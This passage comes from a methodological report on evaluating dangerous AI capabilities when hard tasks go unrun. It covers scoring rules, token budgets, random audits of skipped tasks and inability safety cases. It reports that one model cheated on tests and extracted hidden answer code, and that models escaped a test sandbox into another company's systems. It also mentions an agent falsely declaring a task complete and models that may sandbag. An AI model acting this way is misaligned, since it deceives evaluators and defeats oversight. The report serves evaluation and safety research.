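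Suppose an evaluator runs the example suite from easiest to hardest and stops after three consecutive failures. If the model performs as predicted, the average cost falls from $11,720 to about $700. The average score falls from 46% to 42% because 16% of tests end by chance before reaching band C. Only 1.3% of tests reach band D. A dangerous model that is unusually good only at long tasks has the same 1.3% chance of reaching them. A dangerous model that follows the curve would solve more of band C and reach band D in 46% of tests.

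Wolfe and Linacre (2000), in *How Much Bias in answer till 3 wrong?*, warn against using this rule when questions are close together in difficulty, as the tasks within each band are. In their simulation, the average bias was negligible, but individual results could be badly wrong. Wolfe adds that scoring unasked questions as wrong biases ability estimates, and that treating them as missing leaves a smaller bias.

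That smaller bias is consistent with Mislevy and Wu. A discontinue rule depends only on recorded answers, so the omission is ignorable and the likelihood is correct. Estimates from short tests can still be too low on average, because the rule often ends a test just after a run of bad luck, leaving no later results to offset it.

### How zeros move a time horizon

In its first paper on time horizons, METR recorded failures for GPT-2 on tasks it had not run the model on. GPT-2 could process too little text at once to work with the paper's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a score of zero on every task in two of their three task collections, which held 104 of the 170 tasks. They justified this by noting that a version of GPT-3, a far more capable model, had scored zero on the same tasks. They also found that removing the zeros had a negligible effect.

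Kwa and colleagues give a good example of how to score missing tasks as failures. They disclosed the choice, supported it with evidence from a stronger model, and tested whether it mattered. Scoring the tasks this way had little effect because GPT-2's horizon was only two seconds and nearly all of the missing tasks took humans at least a minute, so the curve already predicted that GPT-2 would fail most of them.

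Zeros have a much larger effect when the model's horizon is close to the length of the missing tasks. To see this in the example suite, give the tasks in the four bands typical lengths of 5 minutes, 40 minutes, 5 hours 20 minutes and 42 hours 40 minutes, and fit METR's curve with both the horizon and the slope free to vary:

| Successes in bands A, B and C | 50% horizon with band D dropped | 50% horizon with ten failures in band D |
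|---|---|---|
| 10, 7 and 1 | 74 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 10, 9 and 7 | 13.5 hours | 6.6 hours |

The curve already predicted ten failures in band D for the weaker model, but it predicts nearly three successes for the stronger one, so entering ten failures halves the stronger model's horizon. Evaluators testing the most capable models are usually in the second situation, so they make a strong claim when they score a task as a failure without a result.

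Successes can change the fit even when the model is weak. One success in band D would raise the weaker model's horizon from 73 minutes to 91. Ten assumed successes would raise it to about 950 hours, far longer than any task in the suite.

Leaving long tasks out of a suite has a similar effect to dropping them, because the end of the curve then depends on results from shorter tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's older suite take 16 hours or more. In March 2026, METR corrected a term in its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The error had increased the horizons of strong models by up to 20% and tended to reduce those of weak ones. More results on very long tasks would have limited the error's effect on the strong models' curves.

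### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June, METR (2026) reported an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the choice of scoring mattered more than anything else. The model exploited faults in the tests, or used forbidden methods, more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

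| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Score as success | over 270 hours | not given |

An attempt that ends in cheating is effectively a missing result, because it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. As a result, the upper end of the interval is almost 900 times the lower end.

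The omission is probably not ignorable either. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding the attempts removes mostly failures and makes the estimated horizon too long, so scoring them as failures would be close to correct. If it cheats whenever a shortcut is quicker, many of the attempts could have succeeded without cheating, and 11.3 hours would be too short. These explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone, though transcripts might help.

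METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. Another option is to repair the faulty tasks and run them again. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might also recover some of the missing results.

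Discarding attempts distorts a result much less when few are discarded and the rest have the same outcome. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network in all 11 completed runs, a figure that excludes unfinished runs. Adding one failure would lower the success rate from 100% to 92% and would not change the conclusion.

### Attempts that ran out of budget

When an attempt reaches its token or time limit, the evaluator knows that the agent had not succeeded by that point, but not whether it would have succeeded later. Medical statisticians call such an observation censored. For example, a patient who is still alive when a study ends has survived for at least that long, and it would be wrong to record a death on the last day.

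How to score the attempt depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Tijmstra and Bolsinova make this point about students who run out of time in exams. A test with a time limit measures ability at a certain speed. Students who work slowly may do better on the questions they reach than they would at the intended pace, so ignoring the unanswered questions can overstate the ability being measured. Similarly, an attempt that spends $10 without success is a failure if the claim is that the agent can solve the task for $10, but it is censored if the claim is about what the agent can do with an ample budget.

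Let $p$ be the success rate with an ample budget and $F$ the share of those successes that would arrive before the limit. The chance that an attempt hasn't succeeded by the limit is

$$1-pF$$

An evaluator who ignores the limit is assuming that $F$ is 100%. The table gives the evidence from ten attempts on band D without a success, for other values of $F$:

| Share of successes that arrive before the limit | Likelihood ratio for 2% over 10% | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
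|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.34 | 26% |
| 50% | 1.51 | 52% |
| 20% | 1.18 | none |
| 0% | 1 | none |

If half of the successes would come after the limit, the upper bound on the success rate doubles. If four-fifths would, ten failures can't rule out any success rate, even 100%. More budget would not have changed an attempt that ended early with a wrong answer, unless the agent gave up because the limit was close.

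The most direct way to estimate $F$ is to run some attempts with a large budget and record when the successes occur. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares security agents, recommends applying lower limits afterwards to the same completed attempts. Luck in separate runs then doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison can still be inaccurate if agents pace themselves according to the budget they are given.

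Recent measurements suggest that $F$ can be well below 100% at ordinary limits. AISI found that some tasks in its cybersecurity suite needed as many as 50 million tokens, and that the latest models' scores were still rising at budgets of 100 million or more. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The Decoder reports that newer models gained more from larger budgets. A fixed limit will therefore understate new models' abilities the most, and can make progress look slower than it is.

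A limit can also change which model ranks first. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work through cybersecurity tasks from start to finish, varied the budget from $1 to $10 per task. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly at the low end because its tokens were expensive, but it could achieve the best results with a large enough budget. Extending the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes raised success rates substantially, and a further extension to 90 minutes helped less.

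An agent that reaches its token limit wasn't necessarily close to success. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet gained almost nothing from a substantially larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on Cybench rises with spending, though very unevenly. On that paper's defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using about a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's models.

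The share of attempts that hit the limit is a poor guide to how many successes the limit prevented. It is better to check whether attempts are still succeeding near the limit. If almost none succeed in the last fifth of the budget, doubling the limit will probably change little for tasks of that kind. If attempts are still succeeding steadily, the evaluator should raise the limit or report the score as a lower bound.

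AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons for cybersecurity, so that results are comparable across models. The longest task in the suite takes humans only 12 hours, and AISI said that without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The published figures are therefore horizons at 2.5 million tokens, and they underestimate what the models can do with a larger budget.

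If no attempt on band D has succeeded, checking for late successes can't show whether the tasks are impossible for the model or the limit is far too low, because the count of successes is zero either way. The evaluator can instead estimate the necessary budget from shorter tasks, using AISI's finding that each doubling of human time multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. If successful attempts at two-hour tasks typically use a million tokens, a 40-hour task should need roughly 8 to 20 million. The evaluator should then report an attempt that stops at 2.5 million as "not run", however much it cost.

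## Running a random sample of the skipped tasks

An evaluator can run a random sample of the skipped tasks, which is less expensive than running them all and avoids relying only on assumptions about their results. A random number generator selects the tasks, and every task on the skip list has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Results from such a sample support conclusions about the tasks that were not run.

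The evaluator has to run the tasks chosen in the first random draw. An evaluator who swaps a selected task for one that is cheaper to run, or draws again because the first selection looks unpromising, no longer knows each task's chance of selection. Recording the random seed before testing lets outsiders check that the evaluator kept to the original draw.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose for now that each task is either solvable, so that every attempt succeeds, or impossible for the model. If $K$ of $N$ skipped tasks are solvable and the evaluator runs $n$ different ones at random, the chance that all of them fail is

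$$P(\text{no successes})=\binom{N-K}{n}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}$$

The first term counts the samples that avoid every solvable task, and the second counts all possible samples. If 10 of 100 skipped tasks were solvable, the model would have a 4.8% chance of failing every task in a random sample of 25. An evaluator who sees 25 failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most nine of the 100 tasks are solvable, without running the other 75.

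Band D of the example suite has ten tasks. If one is solvable, a random sample of five misses it half the time, and a sample of nine still misses it one time in ten. Ruling out a solvable task with 95% confidence therefore requires running all ten.

| Solvable share to rule out | Failures needed, list of 10 tasks | Failures needed, list of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 25 |
| 20% | 8 | 13 |
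| 30% | 6 | 9 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 |

However many tasks were skipped, a random sample of 29 that the model fails every time is enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, that it can solve 10% or more of them. Sampling therefore saves many runs on a list of thousands, but few on a small suite of hard tasks.

A partial sample of band D is more useful for estimating the overall score than for estimating the success rate within the band. Suppose the model has 18 successes in bands A to C and then fails five random tasks from band D. With 95% confidence, at most three of the band's ten tasks are solvable, so the full score lies between 45% and 52.5%. Without those five runs, the range would be 45% to 70%. But the upper bound on the success rate in band D is still 30%, three times the rate that would require safeguards.

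An evaluator could get a longer list to sample from by pooling models. If ten models each skip the ten tasks in band D, there are 100 skipped results, and running a random 25 would be a reasonable check on the forecasts as a whole but a poor check on any one model. If the newest model could solve five of the tasks and the other models none, the sample would miss all five successes 23% of the time.

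### When success is uncertain

Because an agent's results vary between attempts, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each task a probability of success that depends on the agent, the grader and the task. One failure therefore doesn't prove that a task is impossible for the model. If each of the 100 skipped tasks has a 10% chance of success, a random sample of 25 will all fail 7.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% if ten tasks are certain to succeed and the rest are impossible. Even running every task in band D and seeing all ten fail would not exclude a 10% success rate.

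For a given average success rate, a random sample is most likely to contain no successes when the model has the same chance on every task, and least likely when it always solves a few tasks and never solves the others. The earlier figure of 29 failures to exclude a 10% average rate assumed equal chances, so 29 failures are enough however the chances vary between tasks, provided the list has at least 29 tasks.

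The finite-list bound still has an exact meaning when success is uncertain. It limits what one full pass would have found, so 25 failures imply, with 95% confidence, that a pass through all 100 tasks would have produced at most nine successes. A claim about long tasks in general needs a further allowance, because the 100 tasks are themselves only a sample. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, widens its interval in each direction by

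$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha_2)}{2N}}$$

where $\alpha_2$ is the part of the permitted error set aside for this step. With 100 tasks and $\alpha_2$ at 2.5%, the allowance is 15 percentage points, which is more than the whole 10% threshold. This general-purpose formula is loose when successes are rare, but a sharper one could not remove the problem.

### Combining predictions with random runs

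The evaluator may also want an estimate of the success rate on the whole list, including the tasks that did not run. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine predictions with a random sample of results:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-f_i)\right]$$

Here $f_i$ is the predicted chance of success on task $i$, $y_i$ is the result, $\pi_i$ is the chance of running the task, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if it ran and 0 if it did not. Every task contributes its prediction, and a task that ran also contributes the prediction's error, multiplied by $1/\pi_i$ to account for the errors on tasks that did not run.

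The estimate is unbiased because $\xi_i$ equals 1 with probability $\pi_i$, so its average over repeated draws is $\pi_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-f_i)\right]=f_i+\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-f_i)=y_i$$

The predictions cancel out, so the estimate is right on average even if every prediction is wrong. This holds only if the selection probabilities are correct and none is zero.

Dividing by the chance of selection is called inverse-probability weighting. If every $f_i$ is zero, the formula is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, long used in survey sampling. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, point out that survey statisticians, causal inference researchers and machine-learning researchers each independently developed the version with predictions. Machine-learning researchers call this version prediction-powered inference when every task has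 the same chance of selection.

Suppose a list has 100 tasks, each with a predicted success rate of 2% and a 25% chance of selection, and exactly 25 are run. Each failure lowers the estimated success rate by 0.02/(0.25 × 100), or 0.08 percentage points, so 25 failures lower it from 2% to zero. Replacing one failure with a success adds 1/(0.25 × 100), or 4 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 4%. The finite-list formula then gives an upper bound of 15 solvable tasks.

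That 4% is one success in 25 runs. When all the predictions are equal and the number of runs is fixed, the predictions cancel out of the estimate. Predictions make the estimate more precise only if they correctly distinguish easier tasks from harder ones, which is difficult when every prediction is close to zero.

If the evaluator decides on each task with a separate coin flip, the variance for a fixed list of results is

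$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right)(y_i-f_i)^2$$

A success on a predicted failure makes $(y_i-f_i)^2$ nearly 1, and a small $\pi_i$ then multiplies it by a large number. The table shows the effect when exactly one of the 100 tasks is solvable, so the correct answer is 1%:

| Chance of running each task | Cost at $1,000 a run | Estimate if the sample includes the solvable task | Estimate if it does not | Standard deviation |
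|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | 2% | 0% | 1.0 points |
| 25% | $25,000 | 4% | 0% | 1.7 points |
| 5% | $5,000 | 20% | 0% | 4.4 points |
| 1% | $1,000 | 100% | 0% | 9.9 points |

In the last row, 99 out of 100 samples give an estimate of zero and the remaining one gives 100%. These estimates average to the true value, but none of them is close to it. If every run fails, the evaluator should report the finite-list bound instead of an estimate of zero.

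Selecting each task independently also makes the number of runs unpredictable. With a 25% chance for each of 100 tasks, it will usually be between 16 and 34. If 30 tasks run and all fail, the estimated success rate is −0.4%, which is impossible. Skalnes and Oberst recommend fixing the number of runs with a procedure that keeps each task's intended chance of selection. They prove that, for large samples, fixing the number never increases the variance of the estimate. It helps most when the predictions are systematically too high or too low.

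### Favouring the uncertain tasks

Zrnic and Candès propose active inference, which gives a task a higher chance of being run when its prediction is likely to be wrong. The estimate's variance is smallest when that chance is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2]}$, where $y$ is the outcome and $f$ is the prediction. That size is unknown in advance, so for yes-or-no outcomes they use $2\min(f,1-f)$, which is largest when the prediction is 50%.

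This substitute works poorly for predicted failures because it makes a task with a 50% prediction 25 times as likely to run as one with a 2% prediction. The ideal ratio is only 3.6 if the 2% prediction is right, and 1.6 if the true rate is 10%. Zrnic and Candès reduce this problem by mixing their rule with equal selection, which gives every task the same chance. When they update predictions during testing, their default is an even mix, so every task has at least half the chance it would have under equal selection.

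They tested the method on opinion surveys, census data and protein structures. In the best case, it needed over 80% fewer observations than a random sample without predictions. Favouring uncertain items may account for little of this saving. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the code on one of the surveys and found that giving every item an equal chance of selection produced slightly narrower intervals than the even mix. Three other datasets showed a similar pattern. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), which combines cheap automated ratings with expensive accurate ones, also found that a well-chosen fixed sampling rate improved results substantially in every experiment.

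Credit-card fraud is the closest parallel to rare successes among predicted failures. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) used 142,404 transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. Their initial predictor gave 39 of the 223 a fraud probability below 1%. When they sampled 2.5% of the transactions, three methods that favoured uncertain cases produced "95%" intervals that contained the true fraud rate 63% to 82% of the time. For two methods that gave every transaction an equal chance of being sampled, the figure was 92%.

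Wu and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty-based methods too rarely selected the frauds that the predictor had confidently missed. A sample without those frauds gives too low a fraud rate and too small a margin of error. One of the three methods, from *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), had outperformed its competitors on tabular and image data, so a method that works well elsewhere may still fail when positives are this rare. Giving every task an equal chance of selection is safer for an audit of predicted failures. Even with equal chances, though, the fraud sample would contain only about six frauds on average, and an evaluator who runs 25 tasks with a 2% success rate would see an average of 0.5 successes.

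### Sequential evaluation of language models

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) applied these ideas to question-and-answer benchmarks. The method used the results of about 2,200 older language models to predict how each of 2,200 newer ones would do on every question, and updated the predictions after each answer. Its intervals were as narrow as those from random samples four to five times as large. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 questions gave the precision of about 7,500 random ones. The advantage depended on past results. On a benchmark with no past results, where the method had to use those from another benchmark, the largest gain was a factor of 1.32.

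Those intervals are valid only for a number of questions fixed in advance. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built an anytime-valid version. It works as follows:

1. Use earlier models' results to predict the new model's chance of success on each question.
2. Give each question a selection probability, favouring those expected to provide the most evidence against the two ends of the current interval.
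3. Draw a question, run it, and update the confidence sequence.
4. Update the predictions and repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

Hsu and Shekhar compared two kinds of e-value for building the confidence sequence. One is a likelihood ratio between the predicted chances and the closest set of chances whose average equals the rate being tested. Evidence accumulates fastest with this e-value if the predictions are accurate. The other is built by betting on the prediction-plus-correction estimate above, and its performance drops less when the predictions are wrong.

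As with Neyman allocation, small selection probabilities force the betting version to keep its bets small. If $h$ is the smallest selection probability, the largest safe bet that the true rate is below $m$ is

$$\frac{1}{1-m+1/(Nh)}$$

For a rate of 10%, the limit is 0.53 when all questions are equally likely. It falls to 0.09 if the least likely question has a tenth of the probability it would have if all were equally likely.

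Hsu and Shekhar ran experiments on simulated results for 500 questions and stopped at interval widths of 5 to 15 percentage points. No selection rule was best everywhere, but equal chances combined with betting was competitive in all five main simulated settings. The lowest average success rate in those settings was 16%, far above band D. Hsu and Shekhar report how many questions each rule needed but give no overall figure for the savings. They warn that their simplified algorithm, which checks only a grid of possible rates, does not in general keep the promised error rate.

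*CELEUS* reports evaluating 54% to 62% fewer questions than other methods, and its intervals are also anytime-valid. However, it chooses which answers to check after the model has answered every question. This is useful when human marking is the main expense. With agents, the main expense is usually the attempt itself, so the saving would largely disappear.

### Trials on agents

Evaluators have tried random sampling on agent suites, but mainly to estimate total scores. The random subsets that Asgari and colleagues tested needed no correction because every task had the same chance of selection. Most of their other methods followed fixed rules, such as taking the longest tasks first. These rules give some tasks no chance of selection, which weighting cannot correct for.

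Wu and colleagues call agent benchmarks "natural targets" for their leaderboard method but did not test it on one, because running agents at a comparable scale would require far more infrastructure. Their gains also came from thousands of questions and thousands of earlier models, which agent evaluators do not have.

The nearest trial on systems that act in the world is *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which tested robots. When test conditions were chosen adaptively, 60 to 80 trials typically matched the accuracy of 100 random ones. Random testing was still a strong baseline, and the adaptive method relied on a fitted model of the robot's performance, without the correction that makes Zrnic and Candès's estimate unbiased.

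Nobody seems to have published a random audit of the tasks an agent was predicted to fail. The idea could be tested on existing data without running any new tasks. Using the public results behind Ge and colleagues' predictor, a researcher could hide every result with a forecast chance of success below 5%, reveal a random sample, and count how often the bounds hold for the rest.

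## Arguing that a capability is absent when hard tasks were not run

Running a random sample of the skipped tasks can put an upper bound on how many of them a model would have solved. A developer who wants to release the model without further safeguards has to make the broader claim that it can't carry out a dangerous activity, such as breaking into a power company's network. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It usually forms part of a safety case, which is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

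### The premises

For the example suite, the argument has four premises:

1. A model needs certain skills to carry out the dangerous activity.
2. The tasks in band D test those skills.
3. The model failed those tasks, or would have failed them.
4. A model that fails the tasks lacks the skills.

If all four hold, the model can't carry out the activity.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. The argument starts with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's example, an AI system helps someone without security expertise find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the real attack, and finds out how well people at different skill levels do on them. The argument succeeds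 if the system can't raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The template also lists defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. For example, commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly on.

Because every premise has to hold, small doubts about each one add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, for a seven-component fragment of this template, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. With four independent premises, each requires 98.7%.

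Even when evaluators do run the hard tasks, they often lack enough evidence to conclude that a capability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, found that several widely cited negative results came from too few attempts to support the accompanying policy claims.

An evaluator who skips band D can claim only that the model "would have failed" those tasks. This is hard to defend because, even if the 2% forecast is exactly right, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the ten attempts would have succeeded. The evaluator should therefore state the premise as a rate, such as "would succeed less than 10% of the time".

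The reasoning can also be circular. The checklist of defeaters from Barrett and colleagues includes an evaluation whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability being tested. An evaluator makes the same mistake by entering ten zeros for band D because the model seems incapable, then citing those zeros as evidence that it is incapable.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, based on tests of the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, which show that the model lacks a skill the action requires. An evaluator who skips the hardest tasks has to rely more on indirect arguments.

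### The argument since 2024

Inability arguments were always expected to stop working eventually. *Safety Cases* (2024) rated them as potentially strong for weak models but poor at scaling to more capable ones, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities. In early 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that inability arguments would fail within a year. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability.

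The main replacement is the control argument, which claims that a model can't cause serious harm given the safeguards around it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworked an inability case from Google DeepMind to rely mainly on safeguards. It found that many defeaters that would invalidate an inability argument alone matter less in the reworked case, and that there are strong reasons to remove the inability branch altogether. A developer who removes it has less need to run the band D tasks, but has to show that the safeguards would work against a model that can do them.

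### From easier tasks to harder ones

Developers who still argue that a capability is absent often rely on easier tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" risk models, reasoning that a system that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes a developer that calls its cyber challenges "effective rule-out evaluations" because models without those skills are unlikely to conduct autonomous operations or give experts meaningful help.

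A model's failure on an easier task shows that it would fail a harder one only if the harder task can't be done without the skill the easier one tests. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) likewise requires that success at the proxy task be necessary for success at the dangerous one. If a model could do the dangerous task another way, failing the proxy doesn't rule out the danger.

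Models have found ways around the tasks they were set. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). Poor results on the intended exercises would not have ruled out such a breakout.

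The dangerous outcome may not require the skill the model is said to lack. DeepMind assumed in its inability case that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged this assumption in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty software update disrupted 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything.

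A model can also fail the easier task for an incidental reason. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products. One agent handed in a partial file of 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left. Because it stopped early, its result is little evidence about whether it could have finished. Similarly, the DeepMind reviewers noted that a model could fail a long test of strategic rule-breaking because it was bad at planning or exploration, even if it was good at stealth. They concluded that the failures were moderate evidence that the model couldn't do the particular tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous ability in real use.

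Finally, a task that people expect to be easier may not be easier for a model, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on FrontierCyber showed. CSIS points out that training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, so models improve unevenly. A person usually learns the basics of a field before its advanced techniques, but a model may not.

The effect of these problems can be calculated. Let $f$ be the chance that a harmless model fails the easier task, $r$ the share of dangerous models that lack the easier skill but can take another route, and $s$ the chance that a dangerous model with the skill fails for an incidental reason. One failure then favours the harmless hypothesis by

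$$\frac{f}{r+(1-r)s}$$

The table assumes that a harmless model fails 90% of the time and that the evaluator starts with a 5% probability that the model is dangerous.

| Dangerous models that take another route | Incidental failures | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | unlimited | 0% |
| 0% | 20% | 4.5 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 3.2 | 1.6% |
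| 50% | 20% | 1.5 | 3.4% |

Ten failures on band D lower the same 5% to 2.2% and cost $10,000. One failure on a well-chosen easier task can therefore be better evidence at a small fraction of the cost. Repeated attempts and better elicitation can reduce incidental failures, but they don't address other routes.

This shortcut works only if the model fails the easier task. In the example suite, the model solves 70% of band B and 15% of band C, so it shows the easier skills at least some of the time. Predicting band D from those results therefore depends entirely on the assumed curve.

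Passing an easier task doesn't establish that a model has the harder capability, either. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage process.

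Evaluators can check how well one task predicts another. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are, and extending findings to dissimilar tasks only if the proxy predicts results on similar ones with an R² above, for example, 0.25. That threshold is low for concluding that a capability is absent, since up to three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. The check also requires results on the tasks being predicted, so evaluators must run hard tasks on at least some models.

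### What a skip removes

Running the band D tasks tests the conclusion with fewer assumptions than running any easier task. If a model succeeds at one, the evaluator knows the inability claim is false for that task, whatever the threat model or the curve implied. A dangerous model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but an evaluator who skips the band cannot observe such a success.

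Even when every attempt fails, the transcripts can be more informative than the scores. They show whether the agent misunderstood the instructions, lost its notes halfway through, or used up its budget on an approach that could not have worked. They can also reveal a broken checker or a promising route that nobody had considered. A score of 0 out of 10 can mean that every attempt stalled at the start or that every attempt failed on the last step, and the first result supports a claim of inability much better.

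The evaluator also needs these failures to improve the scaffold. Someone who develops the scaffold only on bands A to C may never discover that it stops working after 20 hours.

### Milestones and partial credit

Evaluators can recover some of this information by dividing a long task into milestones and recording how many the agent reaches. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* does this with two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

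Suppose each task in band D has 32 equally difficult steps, and an attempt ends at the first step the agent can't complete. If the harmless model has a 2% chance of finishing a task, it has an 88.5% chance of completing each step. If the dangerous model has a 10% chance of finishing, its chance per step is 93.1%. The harmless model would complete 7.5 steps on average and the dangerous one 12.1, so their progress would differ visibly even though both nearly always fail the task.

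| What the evaluator runs and records | Cost | Expected evidence if the model is harmless | Cost per deciban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, success or failure | $1,000 | 0.22 decibans | $4,500 |
| Whole task, steps completed | $1,000 | 0.50 decibans | $2,000 |
| First eight steps, steps completed | $250 | 0.32 decibans | $780 |

If cost is proportional to the number of steps allowed, running only the first quarter of each task gives more evidence than running the whole task and recording only success or failure. An evaluator could cover all ten tasks this way for $2,500.

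The calculation favors milestones because it assumes that early steps are as informative as late ones. If the dangerous model is better only at the last few steps, the first eight provide no evidence of the difference. The evaluator can address this by starting some attempts from a saved state with the earlier steps already complete. This tests the late steps without repeating the early ones, but it no longer tests whether the agent can keep a long project on track. Milestones also follow the route the designers expected, so an agent that takes a different route may succeed while missing most of them.

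Partial credit can also show whether a larger budget would help. AISI found that performance on its two simulated attacks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used, with no plateau. Suppose a model completes eight of 32 steps with 1 million tokens and 12 with 10 million. If each further tenfold increase added four steps, the model would need about a trillion tokens to finish. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it is better evidence of inability than zero successes at both budgets.

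Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, raise the possibility that a model with partial competence at every component of a dangerous task could learn the rest while working on it, from documentation or its own mistakes. Such a model could narrowly fail every component test and look safe, even though it is close to completing the whole task.

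### Elicitation as a premise

How strongly a failure suggests inability depends on how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one common type of software vulnerability in the original tests for the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

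If the evaluator's scaffold were as weak on band D as the original one was, a model with a true success rate of 10% would succeed only 0.7% of the time. Ten failures would then favour the harmless hypothesis by just 1.06 to 1, compared with 2.34 to 1 under good elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR that found larger differences between elicitation methods than between versions of a model on certain agentic tasks, and concludes that a capability claim that omits the method is really a claim about "a testing configuration".

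For risks that involve sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues say evaluators should keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning on a development set until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. *Safety Cases* recommends training the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks to bring out hidden abilities. This is much harder for band D than for short tasks, because each demonstration could take a skilled person a week. Training on demonstrations can also miss a model that would have solved the task in a way no human demonstrated.

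How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, evaluators need only be better than potential attackers at getting results from the model, which may be possible if the evaluators have tools the attackers lack. For a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what it can do, and there is no accepted way to tell when they have. Models may also underperform deliberately, in which case more attempts under the same conditions add little evidence of inability.

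### The margin below the threshold

An evaluator can miss a dangerous capability, at a cost of $C_{\text{miss}}$, or call for needless safeguards, at a cost of $C_{\text{needless}}$. These costs set the cut-off used earlier, the probability of danger above which the developer should add safeguards:

$$p^*=\frac{C_{\text{needless}}}{C_{\text{needless}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

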